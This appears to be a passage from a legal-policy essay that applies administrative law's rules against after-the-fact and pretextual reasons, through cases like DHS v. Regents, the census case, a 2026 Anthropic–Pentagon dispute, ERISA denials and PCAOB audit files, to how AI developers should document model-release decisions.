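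Courts usually accept an agency's word that its record is complete. This follows from the presumption of regularity, the assumption that officials have done their jobs properly unless someone shows otherwise. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *When Government Gets it Right* (2025) explains that the presumption covers an agency's procedures, the completeness of its record and its officials' motives, but not whether the decision was reasonable or lawful. Marshall similarly wrote in *Overton Park* that Volpe was entitled to the presumption, but that it did not protect his decision from a "thorough, probing, in-depth review."

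The main argument for the presumption is practical. The lawyer interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Voice of DOJ experience makes case for deference doctrine* (2025) says it keeps courts from getting tied up in minutiae, since a challenger has to offer some sign that the record is incomplete before a judge will look into it. The agency also knows better than anyone else which documents it used, though it could use that knowledge to leave out the awkward ones.

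The presumption depends on judges trusting the government, and American judges have recently trusted it less. Just Security's *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) counted more than 60 cases by November 2025 in which courts distrusted information or statements from the government. A later article, Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court's Rejection of the "Presumption of Regularity"*, argues that judges of differing views have stopped giving the administration the usual benefit of the doubt, and that the Supreme Court has now joined them. An AI developer's file would raise the same problem from the start, because the company would choose the documents that outsiders used to judge it.

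### How the two rules differ

The reasons rule limits the arguments an agency can use to defend its decision, while the record rule limits the evidence a court can use to test those arguments. Brown found that a reasonable secretary could have approved the Memphis route on the evidence in the file, but Volpe's approval failed under the reasons rule because Volpe had never decided that there was no feasible and prudent alternative.

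In the Hartsville case, the comptroller said at the time of his refusal that the town did not need another bank. The Supreme Court accepted this curt explanation as his real reason and left the appeals court to check whether the file supported it. If the file did not, he would have to reconsider, and he could not defend the refusal by giving the judge newer figures on Hartsville's banks.

A developer could make either mistake. Suppose a chief executive releases a model in the false belief that the board has decided the matter, while months of reassuring test results sit unread. The results might justify the release, but nobody relied on them. Or suppose the company claims in its system card on launch day that outside experts failed to break the model's safeguards, but receives the experts' report a week later. The company gave its reason on time but did not yet have the evidence, even if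 the report confirms the claim.

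## Telling a fuller explanation from a new reason

The comptroller in the Hartsville case could explain his refusal more fully in court, but he could not have defended it on a different ground. Courts need a way to tell these apart, because officials nearly always say more about a decision once someone challenges it. Much of what they add is legitimate, since an official who wrote one sentence at the time may have had a full argument in mind.

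Officials can use a later statement to explain the reason they gave at the time more fully, for instance by filling in steps they left out. They can also use it to announce a new decision, for which they can give any reasons they like. But they cannot keep the old decision and give a new reason for it.

Suppose a city engineer orders a bridge closed and gives a cracked deck as the only reason. If drivers sue, she can tell the court where the cracks were and why they worried her, but she can't defend the order by adding that the bridge was too narrow for fire engines. She could issue a second order closing the bridge for that reason, but it would apply only from its own date, so it wouldn't justify the earlier months of closure.

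### Two memoranda on DACA

The Supreme Court drew this distinction most clearly in *DHS v. Regents* (2020), on the Trump administration's attempt to end the immigration program DACA. Elaine Duke, the acting secretary of homeland security, had announced the end of the program in September 2017. Her main reason was that the attorney general had advised her it was unlawful. A federal judge in Washington found her explanation inadequate but gave the department 90 days to issue a new memorandum with a fuller explanation (Constitutional Law Reporter, 2020).

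Kirstjen Nielsen, Duke's successor, responded in June 2018, nine months after the original decision. She left Duke's decision in place and explained why she thought it was sound. She repeated that the program was unlawful, then added that serious doubts about its legality were reason enough to end it even if it was lawful. She also gave policy reasons, including that Congress should make such a policy and that the government should send a clear message about enforcing immigration law.

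These additions mattered because Duke's explanation had gaps. The attorney general had objected mainly to the legality of DACA's benefits, such as eligibility for work permits. Duke had not considered withdrawing those benefits while keeping the protection from deportation, and she had not weighed how much people had come to rely on the program. Nielsen did at least discuss that reliance.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five of the nine justices, held that Nielsen could either elaborate on Duke's reason or make a new decision. She chose to elaborate when she left Duke's decision in place, so she could expand only on what Duke had said about the program's illegality. The Court treated her policy arguments as after-the-fact reasons, judged Duke's decision without them, and set it aside.

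Justice Brett Kavanaugh disagreed with the majority about the rule against late reasons, which he thought excluded only reasons that lawyers or judges supply during a lawsuit. Nielsen ran the department and had given her explanation in a formal memorandum under her own name. According to the summary in Oyez's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*, Kavanaugh thought the Court should have focused on that memorandum and that it reasonably explained the decision. He also found it odd for the Court to ignore Nielsen's explanation because it came late, then send the case back so that her department could explain itself even later.

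That last point is hard to answer. The precedents also partly supported Kavanaugh, since many of the earlier cases involved lawyers' arguments. But the Court had been wary of officials' own late statements since *Overton Park*. Some critics concluded that the majority had bent the law to save a popular program. Canaparo (2021) cites several of them, including one who called the decision "deliberately designed for one day and one case only."

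Roberts replied that the problem with a late reason is its timing, whoever gives it. If officials can keep adding reasons, challengers and judges have to keep responding to new ones, and nobody can tell whether a reason persuaded anyone at the time or merely helps in the lawsuit. Nielsen was explaining somebody else's decision to a judge who had just ruled against her department. Her authority over the department allowed her to make a new decision about DACA, but it did not make her a reliable source on why Duke had made the earlier one.

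Another argument concerns political accountability. Eidelson (2020), in *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents*, defended the Court's refusal to consider Nielsen's new reasons. He was hardly neutral, since he had co-written a brief for the winning side. In a 2021 law review article, he argued that the Court had begun to use judicial review to make an administration face the proper political consequences of choices it was free to make. He grouped after-the-fact reasons with "buck-passing" ones, in which officials present their own choice as somebody else's. Duke had said, in effect, that the law gave her no choice. Nielsen said that the administration had good reasons to end DACA even if the law allowed it to continue. Voters may blame an official less for a decision she says the law required than for one she says she chose, so an administration that announces a decision as a legal duty and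 later defends it as a policy has escaped some of the blame.

Nielsen could have put nearly the same text into a new decision ending DACA, and the Court would then have had to consider all of it. That makes the rule look like a technicality, but it also makes the rule easy to follow. But an official who decides again has to take responsibility for the result, consider the current facts and accept new challenges.

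A later secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, took this route after a judge set aside his 2021 decision to end a program that made some asylum seekers wait in Mexico. He withdrew that decision and issued a new one in October, which also ended the program but gave much longer reasons. The Fifth Circuit treated the October memorandum as further explanation of the original decision. Eidelson filed a brief in the Supreme Court stressing how the case differed from *Regents*. In *Biden v. Texas* (2022), the Court agreed that Mayorkas had made a new decision and could rely on his new reasons.

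Kavanaugh's position is most persuasive when the official who made a decision explains it soon afterwards, before anyone has sued. Little of that was true of Nielsen, so the majority was probably right on those facts.

### Reasons given on time that were not the real ones

Officials can satisfy the reasons rule when they make a decision and still offer a pretext, a stated reason that was not the real one. The Supreme Court faced this problem a year before *Regents*.

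In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the question to get better data for enforcing the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. States and cities sued because they feared that households with noncitizens would not respond and that an undercount would cost them federal money.

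Ross seemed safe under both the reasons rule and the record rule. He had given his reason at the time and in his own name. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the evidence in front of him supported his choice, since he had weighed the value of better data against the risk that fewer people would respond.

The government gave the trial court its record in June 2018. It soon added a new memorandum in which Ross disclosed that he had begun considering the question in early 2017 and had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The challengers argued that the record must be incomplete, and the trial judge ordered the government to complete it. The additional documents confirmed that Ross and his staff had begun exploring the question shortly after he took office, tried to get other agencies to ask for the data, and eventually persuaded the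 Justice Department to do so.

Roberts, again writing for a majority of five, found that the voting-rights explanation did not match this history and appeared contrived. The Court sent the decision back to Ross for a better explanation. The government needed to print the census forms, and the administration dropped the question the following month.

The Court accepted that politics, public relations and pressure from interest groups routinely influence agencies, and held that judges may not reject a stated reason merely because the agency also had unstated ones. Similarly, an AI company that releases a model partly to get ahead of a competitor can publish only its safety case without offering a pretext, provided the safety case actually persuaded the people who decided.

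Justice Clarence Thomas warned in dissent that looking for pretext could transform administrative law, because an administration's opponents can always accuse it of bad faith. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* treats this as one of the main objections to such review. The worry is fair, and the majority guarded against it by keeping the *Overton Park* requirement of a strong showing of bad faith. The majority even thought the trial judge had allowed the search for evidence outside the record too early, although documents that emerged later justified the search.

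Ross's extra memorandum shows that a late statement can matter even when it can't count as a reason. He could not have used it to add a new ground for his March decision, but the challengers could use it as evidence of how he had made that decision. It also led them to the documents that defeated the decision.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, raised questions about both new reasons and pretext. The dispute was about a government decision to penalize an AI developer, not a developer's decision to release a model. But it left an unusually clear record of dated documents, so it is a good test of how to tell a fuller explanation from a new reason.

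The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company he would designate it a supply chain risk if it did not agree by 5 p.m. on February 27. Congress created that label for cases where an adversary might sabotage or subvert sensitive military systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on February 26.

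On Friday, February 27, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the department to make the designation and that the decision was final. On Monday, March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract with Amodei, produced a four-page memorandum on the risk. Hegseth made the formal designation on Tuesday, March 3.

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the designation was unlawful. Among other grounds, she found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the designation was arbitrary, partly because the department's explanation appeared to be a pretext.

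Lin inferred from the dates that officials had created the file to justify a conclusion Hegseth had already ordered. Every document supporting the designation dated from March 2 or 3 or from the lawsuit, except a contractor's report of February 26, which contained no evidence of the supposed risks. The rest of the file covered several years of work with Anthropic and recorded no concerns about supply chain risk.

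The government answered, citing *Biden v. Texas*, that a secretary may start with a preference. Lin pointed out that the agency in that case had taken six weeks, long enough for a genuine reconsideration, while Michael's memorandum appeared one business day after Hegseth's order. Her inference from the timing is strong but not conclusive. Michael had been exchanging emails with Amodei since December and could have made up his mind well before he wrote anything down, and a four-page memorandum does not take six weeks to write. But if he had been worried about sabotage, he would probably have mentioned it to somebody, and Lin found no sign of that worry in the record from before the dispute became public.

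His later behavior was also strange. On March 4, two days after calling Anthropic a hostile company and an unacceptable threat to national security, he emailed the company about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." That email was not in the department's file. Lin admitted it as evidence of pretext but said she would have reached the same conclusion without it.

The file also contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. The law required Hegseth to determine in writing that none was reasonably available, and to tell committees of Congress which ones he had considered and why they would not work. He stated the required conclusion but sent the committees six identical letters without that discussion. Michael later said in a sworn declaration for the lawsuit that the department had considered less restrictive means, but he did not name any. Lin concluded that Hegseth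 had stated the result without doing the analysis, particularly since the department could have used its ordinary purchasing powers to remove Anthropic's products.

This is probably her best evidence because it doesn't depend on guessing at anyone's motives. The law required a discussion, and Hegseth did not provide one. Michael's sworn sentence might have passed as a fuller explanation if anyone had given a shorter one in March, but no one did.

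Michael's own account also changed. In his March 2 memorandum, he warned mainly that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. In a March 17 declaration, he swore that this was "reasonably likely" to happen before or during an operation. In his next declaration, on March 24, he dropped the claim and discussed only the danger that Anthropic would tamper with updated models. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access to Claude was not the department's "true concern." They had little choice, because they had no evidence to counter Anthropic's showing that it can't reach or alter a model once the department is running it.

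Lin counted this as a shifting justification. A more charitable reading is that Michael learned he had been wrong about the technology and stopped repeating the mistake, as an honest witness should. The worry about updates was also not entirely new, because he had mentioned in his memorandum that a supplier might make changes that are hard to detect. Under *Regents*, the department could elaborate on that concern. But it had now lost its main reason for the designation and was relying on a secondary one. A court could uphold the designation on that basis only by assuming that Hegseth would have made it for the secondary reason alone, and Michael's memorandum gives no grounds for that assumption.

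Some of the department's other late statements are easier to classify:

- Michael had written that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later explained that he was referring to a meeting in December at which, by his account, Anthropic said the department would have to call it for permission to make an exception to one of its bans. This is a fuller explanation of something he had already said, even if it makes the original phrase look inflated.
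- The government's lawyers argued that ordinary purchasing rules would not deal with the risk Anthropic posed as a subcontractor. Michael had not mentioned subcontractors in his memorandum, so this was a new reason.
- The government also relied on a news article about an internal memo in which Amodei criticized the department. Its own index dates the article to March 4. Lin found no sign that officials knew of the memo when Hegseth made the designation the day before, so it can't have been one of his reasons.

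Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute had filed a brief for the government in a related case. He argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses of it. That is a serious argument for buying from another supplier, which Lin agreed the department was free to do. It does not explain why officials had to label Anthropic a potential saboteur, or why they wrote down their reasons only after Hegseth had announced the result.

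Just Security had proposed a similar division before Lin's August ruling. Judges would largely defer to the military's view of whether a tool is safe to use, but when officials impose a legal penalty on security grounds, judges would ask whether the reason fits the penalty and whether the record supports it. An outside reviewer of an AI company could likewise trust the company's engineers on technical judgments but still check that the company's stated reasons match its own documents.

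### The ruling that went the other way

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and the company challenged that designation directly in the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. Two of the three judges sided with the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on September 25, 2026. The majority concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" because balancing the risks of new technology was his responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the Act's definition of a supply chain risk.

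The two rulings do not formally conflict. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported that when Anthropic tried to use its August victory in the appeals court, the government replied that the designations were "distinct agency actions." But both designations grew out of the same quarrel in the same week, so the judges' very different views of them need explaining.

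Perhaps they started from different ideas of what the government's reason was. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested at the May hearing that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier could justify treating Anthropic as a potential risk. Neither concern depends on Michael's abandoned claim that the company could switch Claude off during an operation. The appeals court's opinion opens by noting that the department acted after Anthropic refused to relax its contractual prohibitions, and Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) also emphasized the refused terms rather than the company's speech.

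If that refusal was the real reason, the government's account changed much less than Lin thought. Hegseth demanded unrestricted access in his February 27 post, and Michael listed Anthropic's insistence on restrictions among the things that had raised the risk. Lin had a reply in her own case, where the government had told her that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever its contract allowed. If so, agreeing to the department's terms would not have removed the danger, yet Hegseth had offered that agreement as the way to avoid designation. These positions are inconsistent, but a judge who thinks distrust was the underlying reason all along will find the inconsistency less damaging than Lin did.

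The appeals court also had a longer series of decisions to consider. By June 4, Anthropic had received the department's answer to its request for reconsideration, and later that month the court joined the company's second petition to its first. An agency that truly reconsiders a decision can give new reasons for the result, as Mayorkas did, so a reason given too late to support a designation made in March may still be in time to support one reaffirmed in the summer.

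The September ruling may not last, because Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely, because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

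### Four signs for a reviewer

To tell whether a late statement is a fuller explanation or a new reason, someone outside the courts can check its date, its author, how much it overlaps with the first reason, and whether the account stays consistent over time, though none of these is decisive alone.

An outsider who first sees a document weeks after its date would want something else to confirm that date, such as the email that circulated the document. In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, for example, Anthropic (2026) listed a determination dated March 3 that it had not received until March 19. That gap is not evidence of backdating, but it leaves the date unconfirmed. It also helps to know what had happened by the time the document was written, because a reason that officials gave before anyone complained deserves more trust than one that answers the complaint point by point.

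The person who made the decision is the best one to write the explanation. A successor like Nielsen may know only what is in the file, and a lawyer has a client to defend. But a reviewer should also ask whether the writer had an interest in the answer. The Pentagon's regulations called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the department instead used one by Michael, who had negotiated opposite Anthropic in the contract talks.

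The most informative sign is usually how much the later statement overlaps with the original reason. A reviewer can put the original reason into one sentence, cross out everything in the later statement that does not help explain it, and see whether what is left still supports the decision. The reviewer would cross out Nielsen's policy arguments but keep her discussion of whether DACA was legal. Suppose an AI developer says at launch that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, and a month later says that its filters block such requests. The later statement may be true and even reassuring, but it is not a more detailed version of the launch claim, because the filters would matter just as much if the model did have the ability.

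Consistency needs the most careful interpretation, because honest people correct their mistakes and a disciplined organization can repeat a false reason for years. It helps to look at what happened to the decision when the reason changed. Officials who discover that their main reason was wrong should at least reopen the question. If they find a replacement within a week and the decision never changes, the original reason probably had little influence on it.

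These checks work best on late statements. Ross gave his voting-rights reason in a memorandum he signed himself on the day of his announcement, and a reviewer with only that memorandum would have found nothing wrong with it. The challengers discovered the problem in documents from the year before.

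## Whether rules made for government agencies fit private AI developers

Elaine Duke, Wilbur Ross and Pete Hegseth all used powers that Congress had created, and judges could make their departments explain how. The case for judging an AI company's chief executive by the same rules is an argument by analogy, and it runs roughly like this:

1. A developer that releases a frontier model makes a judgment that puts other people at risk.
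2. Outsiders defer to that judgment because they cannot redo it.
3. A decision-maker earns deference by actually doing the reasoning.
4. So only the reasons the developer held when it decided should earn it any deference.

Most of this is plausible, but it supports a weaker rule than the one courts apply to agencies.

### Testing the argument

The claim about risk is the easiest to accept. Someone could use a model with Astra's hacking ability to break into the computers of a hospital whose patients never agreed to OpenAI's terms of service. But trucking companies also put strangers at risk, and they aren't asked to explain why they chose a route. The law mostly sets standards for such businesses in advance and makes them pay for harm afterwards. This works less well for frontier models, because developers write most of the thresholds themselves and decide whether a model has crossed them,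 and because payment is a poor remedy for harms on the scale that OpenAI's framework describes. So there is a good case for asking more of a developer when it releases a model that has reached one of its own danger thresholds, though the case is much weaker for a minor chatbot update.

Outsiders can partly redo the judgment. Anyone with a subscription can test a new model soon after its release, whereas the residents of Memphis could not test an unbuilt highway. But subscribers can't test the unrestricted version that OpenAI's own testers use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, whether its results generalize, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. They want independent auditors to see confidential material, including governance records, and to interview staff. Such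 audits would leave the public with less to take on trust, but the auditors would still need a reliable record of what the company knew and when.

The word "defer" also means something different here. A judge defers to an agency because Congress gave the agency the choice. A hospital manager takes OpenAI's word about Astra because she has no better source, and she can stop believing the company at any time. A developer that gives a late reason therefore risks losing credibility but keeps its legal right to sell the model.

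An organization can earn trust through its safety record as well as its reasoning. Passengers trust airlines because planes rarely crash, and few have read a maintenance report. Past safety is less informative about frontier models, since each new one may have dangerous abilities that no earlier one had. Outsiders therefore have to rely more on how the developer reached its decision to release a model.

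The argument's conclusion is too strong in two respects. First, courts count the reasons an agency gave, but the argument is about the reasons a developer held. A developer's release file is the set of internal documents that record the evidence, reasons, dissent and approvals for one release. The developer might have written a good reason in that file and published none of it. Once a reviewer has seen the file and can confirm its date, nothing in the argument justifies ignoring that reason.

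Releasing a model, unlike approving a highway, is also a continuing decision. As long as OpenAI runs Astra on computers it controls, it can withdraw the model, so a reason it finds in October can justify keeping the model available in October, but not launching it in September. This is what Alejandro Mayorkas did when he decided again and gave new reasons. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) for anyone to download can't take them back, so only the reasons it had by that day could have affected its decision.

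### What companies owe outsiders

The most damaging objection is that no legislature gave OpenAI its power to release models. An agency needs a statute's permission to act, while a company may do whatever the law does not forbid. In *Chenery*, Felix Frankfurter mainly wanted to keep judges from making the SEC's choice for it. That concern does not arise when a blogger thinks up a better defense of Astra than OpenAI did, because the blogger is not making OpenAI's decision for it.

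Congress has not delegated power to private AI developers, so supporters of the analogy should concede that a flawed stated reason does not invalidate a release and that no court can order a remand. They can still rely on the arguments about accountability and careful thinking, which don't depend on who granted the power.

Companies routinely make decisions without explaining them. A bakery that stops selling rye bread doesn't have to tell anyone why. Likewise, if releasing a model is legal, an outsider who demands the developer's reasons may have no right to them.

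The best reply is that the large developers have mostly chosen to give reasons. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning on major releases, presumably because it wants people to believe it. A company that gives a reason in order to be believed has little basis for objecting when people ask whether it was the real one. But this reply doesn't apply to a developer that says nothing. A reviewer who penalized late reasons but ignored silence would also reward a company for launching with a two-line announcement, since it would have no earlier reason to contradict. Reviewers therefore have to treat silence at least as harshly as a late explanation. State laws that now require some disclosures make silence harder.

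The third objection comes from corporate law, where the business judgment rule is nearly the opposite of the reasons rule. When shareholders sue over a decision that lost money, the court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless the shareholders overcome that presumption, the court will uphold the decision if it had any rational business purpose. The directors need not have stated that purpose when they made the decision, and their lawyers can offer it for the first time in court.

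Judges have good reasons for this. They know less about business than directors do, and hindsight makes a failed gamble look reckless. Directors who expected to be sued over every loss would take too few risks. Much of this applies to AI developers too. An executive who expects outsiders to examine every sentence of a release file may let lawyers write it, or hold back a useful model for months to avoid defending a close call.

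Still, shareholders chose to buy the stock, share the profits when a gamble pays off, and can vote to replace the directors. The hospital's patients can do none of this. The business judgment rule also decides only whether directors are liable to the company and its owners. A court can refuse to make a director pay for a disastrous merger even if it finds his explanation unconvincing. The rule is therefore a good argument against letting people sue a developer merely for giving its reasons late, but a weak one for trusting those reasons as much as reasons recorded at the time.

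### Insurers that change their reasons

American courts already hold some private companies to rules much like those for agencies. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) governs the pension, health and disability plans that private employers offer. An insurance company often decides who gets paid. If it refuses a claim, ERISA requires it to give specific reasons in writing and to offer a full and fair review. After that review, the claimant can sue.

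Vicki Collier sold insurance for the Automobile Club of Southern California until 2018, when she stopped because of pain in her neck, back and arms. Lincoln Life twice refused her disability benefits, saying she did not meet the plan's definition of disability. Once she sued, Lincoln argued for the first time that she was not credible and lacked objective medical evidence. The trial judge agreed. In *Collier v. Lincoln Life Assurance Company of Boston*, Judge Paez (2022) reversed that ruling for the Ninth Circuit because neither reason was in Lincoln's letters. Lincoln had even omitted from its final letter the passages in which its own doctors questioned her account of her pain.

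The trial judge in Collier's case owed Lincoln no deference and had to decide from the file whether the insurer had been right. If the only problem with late reasons were that they don't deserve deference, he could have considered them. Paez barred them anyway, mainly because Collier had had no chance to answer them during the insurer's own review.

This supports the analogy by showing that courts can hold a private company to its original reasons without deferring to it at all. But the practice rests on fairness to a claimant, which weakens the analogy because a release decision has no claimant. Nobody outside OpenAI receives a letter explaining the proposed release of a model and has a right to reply with evidence. Outside evaluators come closest, but they comment before launch only if the company invites them to.

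Other appeals courts enforce the same rule. The Third Circuit refused to defer to a reading of "trade or craft" that a pension plan first offered in its legal brief. In another case, the Third Circuit quoted a statement of both rules, that a court must focus on the evidence available when the plan decided and may not "consider post hoc rationales." In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that a judge could not uphold a denial by the health insurer Cigna by using a definition from one plan document when Cigna had relied only on a different document.

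*Dwyer v. United Healthcare Insurance Company* (Oldham, 2024) is probably the harshest application. It concerned a 14-year-old girl with anorexia who weighed 75.8 pounds when she entered a residential clinic in February 2015. In July she lost two pounds during a three-day visit home, and United then ended her hospital coverage in a letter that read, "You are better." In court, United suggested that menstruation might explain the lost weight. Judge Oldham refused to consider this because United had not mentioned it in the letter and had claimed there that she was at 100% of her ideal weight. United had also failed to answer her father's appeal about the rate at which it paid the clinic. On that issue, Oldham limited the company to the arguments it had made before the lawsuit, and it had made none.

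He then ordered judgment for the family. Under the Fifth Circuit's precedents, a remand would let an insurer that had kept a poor record make a better one, which would discourage insurers from keeping good records. Courts differ on this point, and in 2005 the Eighth Circuit returned a claim to the insurer Hartford, which had changed its interpretation of "accidental bodily injury," so that Hartford could apply the new interpretation properly. The Fifth Circuit's remedy is better at preventing the kind of second attempt the SEC made in *Chenery*, but it works only because the judge can order the insurer to pay a definite benefit, and nobody could award a model's critics the equivalent.

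Posner (1996), in *Gallo v. Amoco Corporation*, objected to treating a benefit plan like a government agency. Retired Amoco employees wanted the company to count pay for unused vacation when it calculated their pensions. An Amoco official replied briefly that such pay was not "earnings," that the company had always read the plan this way, and that including it would count some earnings twice. A trial judge found the explanation inadequate and ordered Amoco to recalculate benefits for 18,000 retirees, which could have cost the plan up to $125 million.

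Judge Posner reversed. He wrote that a plan has to give its reason for refusing a claim, but not "the reasoning behind the reasons." In court, the plan can defend its interpretation with any relevant argument, but it can't add new facts about the claim, and it weakens its case if it contradicts what it told the claimant. He thought it absurd to penalize Amoco $125 million because an executive's letter was too short.

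Posner's approach would suit AI developers fairly well. A company that released a model because its safeguards had held up in testing could later explain why it trusted those tests, but it could not present a test it ran after launch as part of its original case. However, Posner was dealing with an ambiguous pension plan, and he doubted that questions like the one about vacation pay even had a correct answer. He could accept a short explanation because the interpretation was reasonable on its face. Disputes over a release decision are usually about the reasoning behind the stated reason, so "our safeguards are adequate" is worthless to an outsider who can't find out why the developer thought so.

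ERISA benefit decisions are the best private match for the reasons rule. The insurer makes an expert judgment from technical evidence, often with money at stake, and other people bear the consequences. The main difference is that ERISA claimants are asking for a benefit their plan promised them, and Congress requires that they get an explanation.

### An auditor's working papers

Accounting is a better match for the record rule. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, and inspects their audits. Investors rely on an audit report without seeing the papers behind it, much as the public relies on a system card.

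The PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires an auditor to finish the necessary work, gather enough evidence and complete the supervisors' reviews before letting the client use the audit report. The auditor then has up to 14 days to assemble the final file and must keep it for seven years. The auditor may add to the file later but not remove anything, and each addition must show its date, author and reason. The file must include significant evidence against the auditor's conclusions and any disagreement within the team about important conclusions. An experienced auditor from outside the job should be able to tell from the file what the team did, when, and who reviewed it.

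The limit used to be 45 days, but the board decided to shorten it (Federal Register, 2024). The change has since taken effect in stages, starting with firms that audit more than 100 companies. A shorter limit leaves less time to improve the file once people know how the report was received.

This arrangement addresses the complaint that AI companies move too fast for paperwork. A developer could launch a model on a Thursday and finish organizing the file two weeks later, provided it had completed the tests and the review by Thursday. The delay carries some risk, because someone could add a memo written after seeing the first reactions to the launch. That memo would not be a contemporaneous record, even if filed before the deadline. Dating each document separately would solve most of the problem.

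If the file does not show that an auditor did the work, the board also requires the firm to prove it with "persuasive other evidence." An oral explanation can clarify the written record but is not enough by itself. An appendix to the PCAOB's *AS 1215* (2004) explains that the board first proposed a stricter rule, borrowed from California, under which undocumented work is presumed not to have been done unless the auditor proves otherwise. Some commenters complained that the presumption would be impossible to overcome if oral explanations could not count as proof. Others feared that courts would start using it in lawsuits. The board dropped the word "presumption" but kept the demand for other evidence.

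Auditors also worried that they would have to write down every conversation. The board replied that they did not have to record every conversation or interim conclusion. A developer could reasonably ask for the same allowance, since its engineers change their minds about a model many times before a launch.

Audit standards fit AI developers better than court records do in one respect, because audit working papers stay private but a specialist inspector can read them. An auditor therefore does not have to choose between publishing a client's secrets and asking everyone to trust it. The analogy is weaker on substance, because an auditor checks another company's accounts against detailed accounting rules, while a developer judges its own product using tests that experts still argue about. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body modeled on the PCAOB to oversee independent AI auditors. Such a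 body would make the auditors keep good files, but developers would need a separate requirement to keep their own.

### Missing minutes in Delaware

Delaware's courts decide many of the most important disputes about how American companies are run, and they have set some limits on directors' protection. In early 2015, the ice cream maker Blue Bell had an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, and three customers died. The company recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workforce, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). A shareholder sued the directors for failing to oversee food safety.

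Hunton's *Board Oversight* quotes the court's list of failures. The board had no food safety committee and no regular schedule for discussing food safety. Managers had received warnings before the deaths, but the minutes contained no evidence that they told the board. Blue Bell's lawyers answered that the company had sanitation manuals and outside testing, and that managers reported to the board on operations. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the principle on which the shareholder won. If a board seems to have made no effort to stay informed about a legal compliance issue critical to the business, a court may infer that it did not act in good faith.

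Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill* explains that the court decided only whether the complaint was strong enough for the case to continue, and did not find that the directors had ignored food safety. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors* (2019) repeats an older judgment that such claims rest on "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

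*Marchand* is useful mainly as a reply to the business judgment rule, because it shows that directors can lose the rule's protection if they never looked at the problem. Dangerous capabilities are arguably as central a risk for a frontier AI company as listeria is for an ice cream maker. But the case is a poor match for the reasons rule, because the shareholder sued over a failure to monitor food safety, and the court had no single decision whose reasons it could test. A board could probably defeat a similar claim by regularly discussing safety and recording the discussions, even if its reasons for a particular release were terrible.

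Shareholders also have less access to records than they used to. Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025) explains that, for requests made after February 17, 2025, Delaware's courts can generally order a company to hand over only the documents on a fixed list. Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) sets out that list, which includes minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials directors received in connection with their actions. It does not include ordinary internal email. If some of the formal records are missing, a court may order the company to produce their "functional equivalent."

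The amendment gives companies a good reason to keep proper minutes, because those that do are less likely to have to hand over substitutes for them. But it also makes it easier for a company to use those minutes to conceal a pretext. The challengers in the census case exposed Ross's stated reason as a pretext with documents from outside the original file, the sort of material Delaware shareholders now struggle to get. If the papers of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group never reach the board, a shareholder who asks for board materials won't see them.

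### When the government controls the release

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department overruled Anthropic's release decision by using export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that Anthropic's customers discovered without warning that the government could cut off a critical supplier. The government had published no criteria for doing so and no defined path for getting the models back.

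In this case, a court would ordinarily apply both rules directly, because the Commerce Department is a federal agency using power it got from Congress. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts what the department does under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the chapter that lets people challenge an agency's action as arbitrary. If the June order rested on the 2018 Act, as export-control orders normally do, Anthropic could not have brought the kind of claim that defeated Duke's memorandum on DACA.

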